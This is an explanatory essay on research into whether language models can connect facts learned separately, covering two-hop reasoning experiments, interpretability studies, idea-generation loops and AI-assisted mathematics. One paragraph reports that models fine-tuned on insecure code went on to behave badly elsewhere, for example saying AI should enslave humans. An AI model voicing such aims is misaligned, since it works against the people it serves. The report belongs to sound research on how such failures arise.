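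Some models read each article separately. Others read several together, so they could use one article while predicting the words of the next. All of them then learned to write out the relevant articles from memory before answering a question.

A Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered 57 per cent of the HotpotQA questions after reading the articles separately, and 68 per cent after reading them in groups of six. On the other set of questions, its score rose from 62 to 79 per cent. Groups could be too large, however. A Gemma model that read HotpotQA articles in groups of ten did slightly worse than one that read them separately, and it misstated the contents of nearly half the articles it named correctly.

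The benefit appeared only when the model could use one article while reading another and the researchers regrouped the articles for each pass through the data. This suggests that co-activation during training helps, especially when an article is repeatedly grouped with different ones.

But Prato and colleagues drew the groups from lists that came with the questions, rather than at random. Each list contained the articles needed for one answer and some that merely looked relevant, so the related subjects had already been identified. The models also remembered the articles better after reading them in small groups, so only part of the gain can have come from linking them. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the 3-billion-parameter Llama got the contents wrong in 22 per cent of the articles it had correctly named after separate reading, and in about 5 per cent after reading in groups of six. Every model also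 wrote out what it remembered before answering, so the experiment doesn't test whether models can combine facts without writing them out first.

Packing also took more training. The Gemma model stopped improving after about 1.6 million HotpotQA articles, counting repeats, when it read them separately, and after at least 2.8 million when it read them in groups of four.

### The cost of longer chains

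Small models can learn to chain facts silently if their training includes enough practice. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, a small early language model, from scratch. Their larger invented world had 500 people and 20 relationships, such as "instructor" and "teacher". Each model read all the individual facts and practised on some of the possible questions. Yao and colleagues then tested it on new questions and counted the task as learned if it answered more than 80 per cent correctly.

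| Facts to chain | Possible questions | Smallest practice set that worked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

(They tried only one size of practice set for two facts, so fewer questions might have been enough.)

The model improved abruptly. With a million practice questions, it answered 6 per cent of the four-fact questions correctly. With two million, it answered all of them correctly. By then it had practised on an eighth of the possible questions and could answer the rest, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers.

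Yao and colleagues then tested whether the model needed so many practice questions because the chains were long or because there were many ways to build them. They kept four facts in each chain but allowed only one relationship in the first position and one in the second. The model now learned the task from 20,000 questions. The number of combinations accounted for most of the practice needed, as it did in the counts of word pairs and triples. Starting with short chains and moving on to longer ones considerably reduced the practice needed, but it still grew with each added fact.

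Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on which facts it has practised combining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small model on all the single facts in an invented world and on two-hop questions about some of them. The model could answer a new two-hop question only if the question's second fact had also been the second fact in a practice question. Suppose the model has learned that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. It can name the birthplace of Russ's spouse if a practice question asked for the birthplace of Tom's sister, who is also Hay. If no practice question used Hay's birthplace as its second fact, the model fails, though it can state the birthplace when asked directly.

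*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its models recalled almost every individual fact, but their accuracy on two-hop questions about a held-out group of people stayed at chance, regardless of model size or how the researchers varied the training data. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* measures how much information models of a given size can hold. Its results support the idea that a model must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without writing out the steps, but not if it can write them out.

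If these findings hold for large models, those models should combine facts well when many texts already do so, as with singers and their spouses, and poorly otherwise. They would therefore do poorly at making connections that nobody has made yet.

The restriction may not be absolute. Controlled experiments often correct the model only on its final answer, whereas developers train language models on every word of a text. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), models trained on every word learned to answer questions whose bridge had never served as a bridge in training. Their accuracy peaked at an average of 0.78 or higher, then declined even though the models could still recall both facts.

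### Both facts in the prompt

A model doesn't have to recall facts that are in its prompt, so putting both facts there tests whether co-activation is enough to connect them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) ran this test on models trained from scratch on ordinary web text. The largest had 8 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and each training run cost about $100,000.

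The prompt had seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, and three more each linked another person to one of the first three as born in the same year. The last was a question about the birth year of someone in the second group. For example, if Bill was born in 1962 and Dev was born in the same year as Bill, when was Dev born? A model that picked one of the three stated years at random would be right a third of the time.

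Almost every model stayed near that level. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers, the standard design, did better, at about 50 per cent. A model would get that score if it followed the link in one question out of four and guessed in the others. This advantage mostly disappeared when Allen-Zhu spread about 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text among the sentences. Using cities or colleges instead of birth years didn't help.

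The same models were almost perfect when a short prompt stated the year they had to give. So they could read the sentences but couldn't make an inference that most people would find trivial. This is a derivation failure, since the models had all the facts they needed in the prompt, and it shows that co-activation doesn't guarantee derivation.

These models were far smaller than the leading ones, and Allen-Zhu tested them before the later training that teaches models to answer questions or reason, so the result does not describe the systems that people use. The models probably failed because they lacked practice. In Allen-Zhu's earlier work, a model with under 100 million parameters quickly learned to follow such links when its training included many examples. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends adding simple reasoning exercises early in training.

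In *ImplicitHop* (October 2026), Detkov, Karish and colleagues tested 15 much larger open models, the biggest with 2.8 trillion parameters. They switched off written reasoning and asked questions that chained up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" To test a model's memory, they used only chains in which the model knew every fact. When they put the facts in the prompt instead, they gave everything an invented name so that the model couldn't rely on memory, and added sixteen other chains as distractions.

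DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered every question correctly with two facts in the prompt, but only 37 to 64 per cent with the same kind of facts only in memory. With three facts in the prompt, all three got at least 94 per cent right. With four facts, Kimi got 81 per cent right from the prompt, but no model got more than 12 per cent right from memory. With six facts in the prompt, Kimi fell to 29 per cent and the other two did no better than guessing.

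So large models can do what Allen-Zhu's could not, and they struggle with two facts mostly because they have to recall them. But their success depends on the task. Detkov and colleagues also gave them a list of links among 50 to 60 arbitrary labels, such as "AB-CD", and asked for a label exactly two links away from a given one. The three models could nearly always name a direct neighbour, but named a label two links away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. Several routes lead out of each label, and the model also has to exclude direct neighbours, whereas a Wikidata question describes a single route.

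All 15 models were open, so these figures don't directly measure the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The models also weren't allowed to write out their reasoning. Most current systems can do this, and users seldom prevent it.

### Patterns spread over many examples

In other experiments, models seem much better at connecting what they learned separately. Researchers call this ability out-of-context reasoning. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) traces the term to a 2023 paper by Berglund and colleagues, who used it for a model's ability to recall facts from training that are not in its context.

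The best-known demonstration is *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model on statements of the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. None of the statements named the coded city. Without the distances in its prompt or any chain of thought, the model could then say that the city was Paris and answer further questions about it. Other models, trained only on the results of single coin flips, could say whether the coin was biased. Treutlein and colleagues also reported that the ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with complicated patterns.

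Models can also pick up patterns in their own behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code. The examples never described the code as insecure, but the models could afterwards say that the code they wrote was insecure. In another paper that year, Betley and colleagues found that such training made models behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The models seem to have learned something about the intention behind the code, which no single example stated.

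Terry tested whether a model would connect sport and politics in this way. He fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on 98 answers naming a favourite team from the coastal states of the US, and another on 99 answers naming a team from the South. He expected the first copy to become more liberal and the second more conservative, because people associate those regions with those politics.

Both copies changed their answers to nine political questions, but not as he expected. The two copies mostly gave similar answers, with no clear lean to either side. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, while the original model almost always gave 9. When he asked them to explain such answers, they often contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense, such as "shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

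Terry suggests that the models may have simply learned to express opinions, or may have lost some coherence. A third copy trained on favourite colours would help distinguish these explanations from an effect of sport. The study shows that narrow training can have wide effects, but not that a model inferred politics from geography.

### Whether the findings conflict

A model can identify Paris from scattered distances but can't find the birthplace of Russ's spouse from two plain statements. This is probably because of what each task rewards during training.

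A model that treats the coded city as Paris can predict every distance more easily. The same assumption helps it predict both the distance to Madrid and the distance to Berlin. Training adjusts the weights to improve prediction, so hundreds of examples all push the model towards the hidden fact. The model therefore learns the connection during training, before anyone asks about the city.

Nothing similar happens with Russ and Hay. The documents that say whom Russ married are separate from those that say where Hay was born, and knowing one fact doesn't help the model predict the other. The model can therefore learn both perfectly without connecting them. It has to connect them when someone asks the question, in the short calculation before the first word of its answer.

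On this account the findings don't conflict, and they even overlap. Once a model has learned that the coded city is Paris, it has to combine a new fact with an old one to name the city's country, which the models tested by Balesni and colleagues could sometimes do. But nobody has shown directly that the difference in rewards explains the difference in results, and the experiments also differ in the models, the kind of fact and the number of examples.

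The account fits Daniel Kokotajlo's suspicion that training had given models little reward for making connections. Training would reward a model for a connection that makes many texts easier to predict, but hardly at all for one between two isolated findings. Swanson's link between magnesium and migraine looks more like the second kind, since a reader could predict the words of either group of articles well enough without reading the other.

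The two-hop tests are also easier than Swanson's problem in one respect, because the model is given the question, while someone looking for a new treatment also has to think of it. The question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" shows that the two facts belong together, and in what order, much as Gick and Holyoak's hint directed students to the general's story.

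## What happens inside the network, and what written reasoning changes

In the separate-document experiments, models could usually find the birthplace of Russ's spouse if they wrote out the steps, but not if they had to answer immediately. To find out what writing out the steps changes, researchers have traced what a network computes between reading a question and producing the first word of its answer.

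### One question, layer by layer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token in the text. A stack of layers, each with its own weights, adjusts the vectors in turn. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's vector to predict the next token.

In each layer, an operation called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. A second operation then works on each token separately, and many researchers think it supplies much of the model's factual knowledge.

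Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced how six models complete sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To rule out memorised associations, they left out sentences that a model could complete from a fragment such as "The spouse of Imagine is". They read a vector from inside the model by copying it into another prompt, which led the model to name and describe whatever the vector represented. If the model wrote about John Lennon, the performer of Imagine, they concluded that the vector contained the bridge entity.

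One of the models, Llama 2 13B, has 40 layers. When it answered correctly, the bridge entity, Lennon, first appeared at about layer 8 on average, in the vector for "Imagine". Information moved to the word "is" at about layer 15, and the answer appeared there at about layer 17. So the model activates the idea of Lennon internally, even though his name isn't in the text. The method found the bridge at "Imagine" in only about half of the correct cases, but it can easily miss a bridge that is there.

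This order can cause errors because the calculation goes through the layers only once, from bottom to top. Suppose that only the layers below 15 can look up Lennon's wife. If someone asks for the spouse of John Lennon, his name is in the question, so those layers find the answer. In the longer question, the information about Lennon reaches the last word only at layer 15, after the layers that could have looked up his wife.

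A person would have the same difficulty with an encyclopedia she could leaf through only once, from A to Z. She could look up "Imagine", find that Lennon performed it, and turn ahead to L. But if she looked up "Thriller" and found that Michael Jackson performed it, she couldn't look him up, because she would already have passed J.

Biran and colleagues tested this explanation on questions that the models got wrong even though they had stored both facts. They ran each question again, inserting a vector from a later layer at an earlier one so that it passed through the layers in between. This corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the answers, depending on the model and the word whose vector they used.

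However, they counted a question as solved if any choice of two layers worked. An 80-layer model has 3,160 such choices, so some of the successes may be luck, and nobody would know in advance which choice to make. Their evidence on timing is also mixed. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later on average when the model failed than when it succeeded, as the explanation predicts, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

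### What the later layers learn

Zhang and colleagues' small model could use a fact as the second step only if it had been trained to use it that way. They propose an explanation for why the later layers might be unable to look up the fact.

Their eight-layer model had usually found the bridge by layer 5. When it learned a single fact, such as Hay's birthplace, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only had to turn it into an output, so the upper layers never learned to look up Hay's birthplace. But in the question about Russ's spouse, the model uses its lower layers to find Hay, so the upper layers have to look up the birthplace.

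The researchers tested how much computation the upper layers were doing. For single facts, a linear formula could predict the vector at the top layer almost perfectly from the one at layer 5. The formula did much worse for two-hop questions, so the upper layers were doing more computation on those. The researchers then trained the upper layers further on the single facts that had caused failures, supplying those facts as internal vectors. This substantially improved the model's answers to two-hop questions that used those facts, though the extra training included no two-hop questions.

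This adds to and partly corrects Biran and colleagues' suggestion in *Hopping Too Late* that a transformer may run out of layers. Zhang's model had layers left, but they had not learned to do the lookup during training, so adding more layers would not be enough.

The finding may also help explain why the models that Balesni and colleagues tested could sometimes combine a new fact with an old one, but not with another new one. Ordinary texts often contain indirect descriptions such as "the author of Hamlet", and learning to predict what follows them could train the upper layers to look up facts about Shakespeare, but no such texts mention Hay. This is a conjecture, and results from a small model trained on symbols may not apply to a large one trained on the web.

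### Going through the same layers twice

An obvious remedy is to send the bridge back through the layers that can look it up. A looped transformer does this by applying the same layers two or more times. Four layers used twice take about as much computation as eight separate layers, but need about half as many weights.

When Zhang and colleagues looped their model, it correctly answered 97 per cent of questions when only the second fact was missing from the practice questions, and 84 per cent when both facts were missing. The ordinary model had stayed near chance on both kinds. With sentences based on Wikidata, the looped model scored 79 per cent on the first kind and 66 per cent on the second.

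Looping alone did not work in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. The models learned single facts about two separate groups of 500 entities, trained on two-hop questions about one group, and were tested on two-hop questions about the other. A plain looped transformer answered at most 1.2 per cent of the test questions correctly, and an ordinary eight-layer model did no better. One likely reason is that these models had less practice. They were trained on two two-hop questions for each fact in the practice set, whereas Zhang's model was trained on about seven.

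The researchers then introduced a looped design called Baton. Between the two passes, a Baton model converts its prediction of the bridge into the vector that stands for that word in ordinary text, and stores it where the second pass can read it. When the researchers skipped this conversion and stored the bridge in the network's internal form, accuracy stayed at about 3 per cent or lower, even though the first pass had identified the right bridge for at least 99.9 per cent of the questions.

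How well Baton worked depended on what the training rewarded. Some models learned only to predict the answer to each question, and others had to predict every token. These are the averages over six runs of the most successful version:

| What the model learned to predict | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 99% | 99% |
| Every token | 78% | 49% |
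| Every token, with frequencies in place of unpredictable tokens | 93% | 73% |

The last row shows tests of a possible cause of the decline. Many words in a sentence don't follow from the words before them. After "Tom's sister's", for example, the next word might be "birthplace" or "teacher". A model can improve its predictions by memorising which of these happened to occur in training, and that might interfere with general lookup. The researchers replaced such words with the frequencies of all possible continuations in one test, and with equal probabilities in another. Both changes raised the peak, but neither prevented the decline.

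At the end of training, the models still recalled every fact about the test group, and in nearly every run they identified the right bridge for at least 86 per cent of questions. Supplying the correct bridge raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. The failure was in the second lookup, and the researchers don't know how predicting the other words damages it.

These models had only about 3.4 million parameters and processed one kind of sentence, so the decline may not occur in large models. But it is a reason to distrust experiments that train a model only on answers, because a model might learn to combine facts that way and lose the ability under the training that real language models receive.

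### Writing the missing item down

Once a model has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" into its context, the name enters at the bottom layer as an ordinary word, and every layer can use it. A chain of thought therefore solves two problems that arise when the bridge, here Lennon's name, stays inside the network. The bridge can appear after the layers that need it, and its internal form can be one those layers can't use. Any language model can write a name this way, while Baton does something similar inside the network.

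Writing helps even though it gives the model no new information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, argue that this is because training texts mostly mention closely related things together. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages link France directly to its capital's climate. A model can predict well from France to Paris and from Paris to its climate, but has had little training in going directly from France to that climate.

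The same argument applies to probabilities. Suppose that rain in the hills (A) affects whether a ferry is cancelled (C) only by raising the river (B). Then

P(C | A) = P(C | B) P(B | A) + P(C | not B) P(not B | A).

If the river is high on 90 per cent of rainy days, and the ferry is cancelled on 80 per cent of days with a high river and 10 per cent of other days, the chance of a cancellation on a rainy day is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Someone who has never seen records of rain and cancellations together can work this out by first considering how likely the river is to be high. If he guesses directly, he may use the overall cancellation rate instead.

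To test this, the researchers made ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. For each world they trained a small transformer on a million samples. Each sample showed only one variable and those within a few links of it, and 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together. They then gave the model the value of one variable in such a pair and asked for the probability of the other. They measured the error as the average squared difference between the model's estimate and the true probability.

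The models made smaller errors when they first wrote down values for the intermediate variables. It hardly mattered whether the researchers or the model chose these variables, but writing down irrelevant ones didn't help. When the models answered directly, their estimates tended towards the variable's overall frequency, like the guess about the ferry.

Writing out the steps made little difference when the samples showed nearly all the variables at once. It also did not reliably help when the samples grouped variables that had little influence on each other, because the model then had no accurate short steps to chain. Models that learned from neighbourhoods and reasoned step by step also needed less training. A model that answered directly needed more than three times as much to do equally well, even though it saw whole worlds, including the pairs that the others never saw.

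These worlds are much simpler than anything people write about, but Swanson's medical articles were local in the same sense. Some linked fish oil to blood, and others linked blood to Raynaud's disease. A model that writes out its reasoning should be able to make this kind of connection, but someone first has to ask about both of the things being connected, as in the two-hop tests.

### Finding the right facts in the prompt

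A model with all the facts in its prompt still has to pick out the ones that belong together. Guo, Zhu and colleagues studied this with a three-layer transformer in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025). Each prompt contained five chains of two facts, equivalent to "Al is the father of Ben" and "Ben is the father of Carl". The prompt ended with the first name in one chain, and the model had to give the last.

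For roughly the first 400 training steps, the model learned only to pick one of the five final names at random. After about 800 steps, its accuracy suddenly rose to almost 100 per cent. We need to look at how attention works to see what had changed.

For each token, an attention operation computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the query qᵢ at token i with the key kⱼ at every token j up to that point, and gives token j the weight

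exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ).

The weights add up to 1. The operation then copies a mixture of the values to token i in those proportions. (Practical versions also scale the products before this step.)

While the model was guessing, the last token gave equal weight to every name that came second in a fact. The network cancelled out names that also came first in another fact, such as Ben. That left the five final names, with no way to choose among them.

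After the jump, the first layer labelled each name with the one before it, so Ben was labelled "Al" and Carl was labelled "Ben". When the prompt ended with Al, the second layer found the name labelled "Al", which was Ben, and copied it to the last token. The third layer then found the name labelled "Ben", which was Carl. Each further step takes another layer, so this method needs k + 1 layers for a chain of k facts.

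Guo and colleagues found signs of the same guessing in Llama 2 7B, an older model with no special training for this task. Adding one irrelevant chain to the prompt halved the probability the model assigned to the right answer. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one irrelevant chain each, the model usually chose correctly even when a prompt contained four. This fits Allen-Zhu's view that models failed to work out Dev's birth year mainly because they lacked practice.

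It also shows that a large attention weight does not mean that a model has noticed something in the way a person would. When psychologists or philosophers say that a juror attends to testimony, they mean that she concentrates on it and has less capacity left for other things. A transformer's attention is a rule for copying numbers, and it runs at every token in every layer, usually several times in parallel. During the guessing stage, attention at the last token gave weight to both Ben and Carl, but the model still had not connected them.

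A model can extract useful information from its context and still fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid. The prompt listed the words visited on a random walk between neighbouring squares. As four open models read the list, their vectors for words on neighbouring squares became more alike, forming a rough map of the grid.

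The researchers then added examples of a rule, such as answering with the word two squares down, and asked the models to apply it to another word. The models got only about 40 per cent right on a four-by-four grid. Some got more than 75 per cent right when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The vectors for the same words also reflected the grid less accurately in the examples than in the walk. As with the bridge that arrives too late, the network contained the information but could not use it where it was needed.

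Models that write out long reasoning did better, but not consistently. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt stated the coordinates. Without written reasoning, Pro got worse, while Flash sometimes got much better. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that written reasoning, however long, helps only if it includes what the model is missing, in this case the layout of the grid.

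### A workspace of unspoken words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compare part of a model's internal activity with conscious thought. They draw on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes outside awareness, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared space that many of these processes can read.

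The researchers looked for internal states that a model could readily put into words. They measured how a small change to a vector at one layer would affect the vectors at the top layer, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. If h(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and token t, the average is

J(ℓ) = E[∂h(top, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)],

where t′ is the same token or a later one. Multiplying a vector by J(ℓ) and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model write, now or later.

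For example, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It output only the count, but the lists from its middle layers included "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done". When the researchers suppressed this kind of activity, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning inside the network. This result is better evidence than the lists alone because it shows that the model was using these states.

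The comparison with human attention holds in some respects. In the theory, the workspace holds only a little at a time, and attention influences what gets in. In the model, only a small number of these word-like concepts were strongly active at once, and an instruction could keep one active while the model did something else. Gurnee and colleagues also saw some competition among concepts.

But the brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate between regions, whereas a transformer's signals move only upwards through the layers during a single pass. The researchers found no clear counterpart to the brain's separate specialised processors, and they don't know whether concepts enter the model's workspace as abruptly as they do in people, according to the theory. Their method mainly detects concepts that a single token can express, so it can't count every active concept. The researchers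 make no claim about whether the model has experiences.

Anthropic asked several outside experts to comment on its report. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, two of them, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, had helped develop the theory that inspired the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that they exchanged questions with one of the Anthropic researchers while writing their commentary, and that the researchers were still revising the report, partly in response. This kind of review can catch mistakes, but it is not an independent replication.

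A small workspace might help explain why models fail at long chains when they can't write anything down. But those failures would also occur if the facts were available only in layers the model had already passed. To compare the two explanations, researchers could check whether the bridge is in the workspace when a model gets a two-hop question wrong. If it is, the lookup that should follow failed; otherwise, the bridge never entered the workspace.

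## Discoveries by AI systems and the search for connections

Someone hoping for a discovery usually has to find the right question first, or get the model to find it, whereas a researcher testing a model on two-hop questions supplies the questions. In 2025, several people tried to explain why models trained on so much text had discovered so little, and they differed on how much of the difficulty lies in finding the question.

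### Three explanations from 2025

In his conversation with Patel, Alexander doubted that anyone had tried to make a model look for connections systematically. The program he imagined would compare every combination of words the model knew, write similar-sounding ones on a scratch pad, and think harder when many words of one type turned up there. He expected a first version to fail because there are too many combinations. He thought people avoid this problem because most ideas that reach consciousness are at least "the kind of things that could be true". A model would need similarly good heuristics to choose what to compare.

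Kokotajlo asked whether anyone had seriously built such a program, whether a larger model would make connections without one, and whether anyone had trained a model to make them. He thought training mattered most. Patel objected that companies had a strong incentive to train such a valuable skill. Kokotajlo replied that the training would be very hard to set up. A company can score code by running it, but it would have to run a clinical trial to score a proposed treatment.

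In July 2025 Gwern offered a third explanation, that models do no background thinking. A model computes only when prompted, while people keep thinking between tasks, especially at rest, when a set of brain regions called the default mode network is active. Gwern's evidence is mostly his own experience that stray ideas stop coming while he works intensively and surge when he takes a break. The experiments on breaks and sleep give this only mixed support.

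Alexander and Gwern both thought a program built around an existing model might find new connections. If Kokotajlo is right, such a program will disappoint until developers train models differently.

### Gwern's day-dreaming loop

Gwern described his program in enough detail for someone to build it:

1. Draw two concepts at random from a store of facts.
2. Prompt a model to look for a link between them that isn't obvious, for example by asking whether they represent a similar problem in different fields or contradict each other.
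3. Prompt a model to act as a critic and score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. If the result is good enough, add it to the store.
5. Repeat whenever the system has nothing else to do.

The loop relies on the gap between figuring out and checking, since the critic only has to recognise a good idea.

It draws only two items at a time, but Gwern thinks this may be enough to find links among three or more. If it draws "happy" and "hapless" and stores a note that both may contain an old word for luck, it can later draw that note together with "perhaps". Each new note also creates many new pairs, since in a store of 50,000 items it can be paired with any of them.

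Gwern acknowledges that this works only if at least one of the pairs looks interesting by itself. The evidence in *12 Angry Men* shows how it could fail. A loop might infer from the woman's testimony and the time a train takes to pass that the train had been passing for about ten seconds. A critic looking for novelty would discard this conclusion as dull, though it is true, because it matters only when combined with the old man's testimony. Gwern suspects that combinations of this kind are too rare to be worth pursuing.

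The critic would also have to be very accurate. Suppose that one pair in 10,000 contains a valuable link, and the critic accepts 90 per cent of those pairs and only 1 per cent of the rest. After a million draws, the store would contain 90 valuable links and about 10,000 worthless ones, which the loop would then combine with everything else. Gwern sees this danger and asks whether an outside judge should review results before the system saves them.

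Gwern guesses that this background search might cost up to 20 times as much as the useful work, a figure he bases loosely on the human brain. He also says that a good solution might cost a hundred times as much as the model's ordinary work on a task. Few users would pay this much for an occasional insight, but he thinks companies might run expensive day-dreaming systems to produce training data for cheaper ones. Competitors often train their models on a rival's answers, but they could not easily copy insights they did not know to ask for.

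### Attempts to build it

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, describes trying to build much the same thing with models from early to mid 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. When he gave them two ideas and asked for connections, the results were vague. Given touch screens and mycelium (the threads of a fungus), a model might propose touch screens that use the networked nature of mycelium, with little indication of what that would mean.

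He had trouble even drawing facts at random, because a model repeatedly asked for a fact kept returning the same few. He eventually asked Claude for twenty facts about one discipline after another and saved the answers in a file. He also tried filling the prompt with poetry, prose and facts, to imitate a person half-thinking about several things, but the models answered as if this material weren't there.

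The results improved when he restricted the ideas to mechanisms and gave the system a specific problem that he knew a lot about. Knowing the subject also let him tell good ideas from bad ones, which he had often been unable to do in unfamiliar subjects. The system then produced a few ideas that were new to him and seemed promising. He judged them himself and reports no test of whether they worked, so this is modest evidence of success. The failures are more informative, because the models had both ideas in context and still found nothing useful to say about them, which shows that co-activation was not enough. The improvement came when a person chose the problem, which Gwern's loop leaves to chance.

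Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, also starts from a goal that a scientist sets. Several copies of the Gemini model, each with its own role, propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and rework the best ones. Google reported that the system had suggested existing drugs that inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

In its best-known test, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked the system how a family of mobile pieces of DNA had spread to so many species of bacteria. Its top hypothesis was that this DNA attaches to the tails of different viruses. The team had already found this but not yet published it. The discovery was less independent than it looked, because the system also had a 2023 paper from the same team about this DNA taking virus tails. Penadés said afterwards that everything had already been published in separate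 pieces and that the system had put them together. If so, it did roughly what Swanson did with fish oil, except that the scientists supplied the question and one of the most important pieces.

### Finding old solutions and writing new ones

The fullest record of AI discoveries since then comes from mathematics, and much of it concerns problems posed by Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the unsolved problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom objected that GPT-5 had only found published solutions he didn't know about, since "open" on his site meant that he personally knew of no solution. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, as the neglected 1973 report on magnesium and migraine showed, but GPT-5 had not made the connection itself.

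By January 2026 the distinction was harder to draw. The mathematician Terence Tao reported that an AI system had solved Erdős problem 728 more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt, and that, unlike in most earlier cases, nobody had found the same result in print. But the system had used existing methods, and Tao added that Carl Pomerance had since shown that the methods of one of Pomerance's earlier papers also solve the problem. Mathematicians may have neglected the problem partly because Erdős's original wording allowed trivial solutions. So they already had a suitable method, and the AI was the first to apply it to this problem.

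### Numbers that do not divide one another

Problem 1196 impressed specialists the most. On 13 April 2026, Liam Price, who according to Nature had no formal training in mathematics and had not yet attended university, gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro. The model produced a proof in about 80 minutes.

The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. For example, {6, 10, 15} is primitive and {3, 6} is not. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every number a in a primitive set is at least x, then the sum

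Σ 1/(a log a)

is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Before 2026, the best result was a limit of about 1.399, which Jared Lichtman had proved.

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, explain the method, which they developed from the model's output. Take a number n and divide it by one of its factors q, chosen at random with probability

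Λ(q)/log n.

Here Λ is the von Mangoldt function, which equals log p if q is a power of the prime p and 0 otherwise. For instance, the process divides 12 by 2 with probability 0.28, by 4 with probability 0.28, and by 3 with probability 0.44. These probabilities add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. The process repeats this with each new number until it reaches 1. Each number it visits divides all the earlier ones, so the process can visit at most one member of a primitive set.

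We can also run the process in reverse, starting from 1 and multiplying. With suitable probabilities, it visits each large number a with a probability close to 1/(a log a). Since it can never visit two members of the same primitive set, their probabilities add up to at most 1, which gives the conjectured limit.

The ideas were all familiar. The von Mangoldt function is a standard tool for studying primes, and the random process is a Markov chain, which means that its next step depends only on its present state. Tao (2026), who coauthored the paper, writes in a blog post with the same title that the approach looks very natural in retrospect. Much of the earlier work had implicitly relied on a different Markov chain, which always divides by the largest prime factor, and this made the limit too high. In the discussion on Bloom's website, Tao said that the AI had "inadvertently highlighted a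 tighter connection" between Markov processes and the study of how whole numbers break down into primes.

This is a failure of logical omniscience in the strict sense, unlike the missed link between "happy" and "perhaps", because the result follows from mathematics that specialists already knew. Alexeev and colleagues think that researchers had overlooked the method since a paper by Erdős in 1935. Lichtman, who had worked on the problem for years, compared the method to a chess opening that players had neglected out of convention. This suggests that experts knew the mathematics they needed but habitually used other methods, which is a retrieval failure. But they would also have had to find the right probabilities and prove that these worked, so part of the difficulty was derivation.

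Price chose the problem, but there is no sign that he told the model what to connect it with. In that respect, the model did more than the systems that Goedecke and Google built to work from a scientist's goal and relevant material.

### How the model came to the idea

In comments on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, mathematicians tried to work out where the idea had come from. Users can read only a summary of the model's reasoning. According to one commenter, the summary shows that the model quickly arrived at the idea of a random chain that meets a primitive set at most once. It then turned to other approaches, at one point looking for counterexamples, and later returned to the idea. The von Mangoldt function, on which the proof depends, does not appear in the summary.

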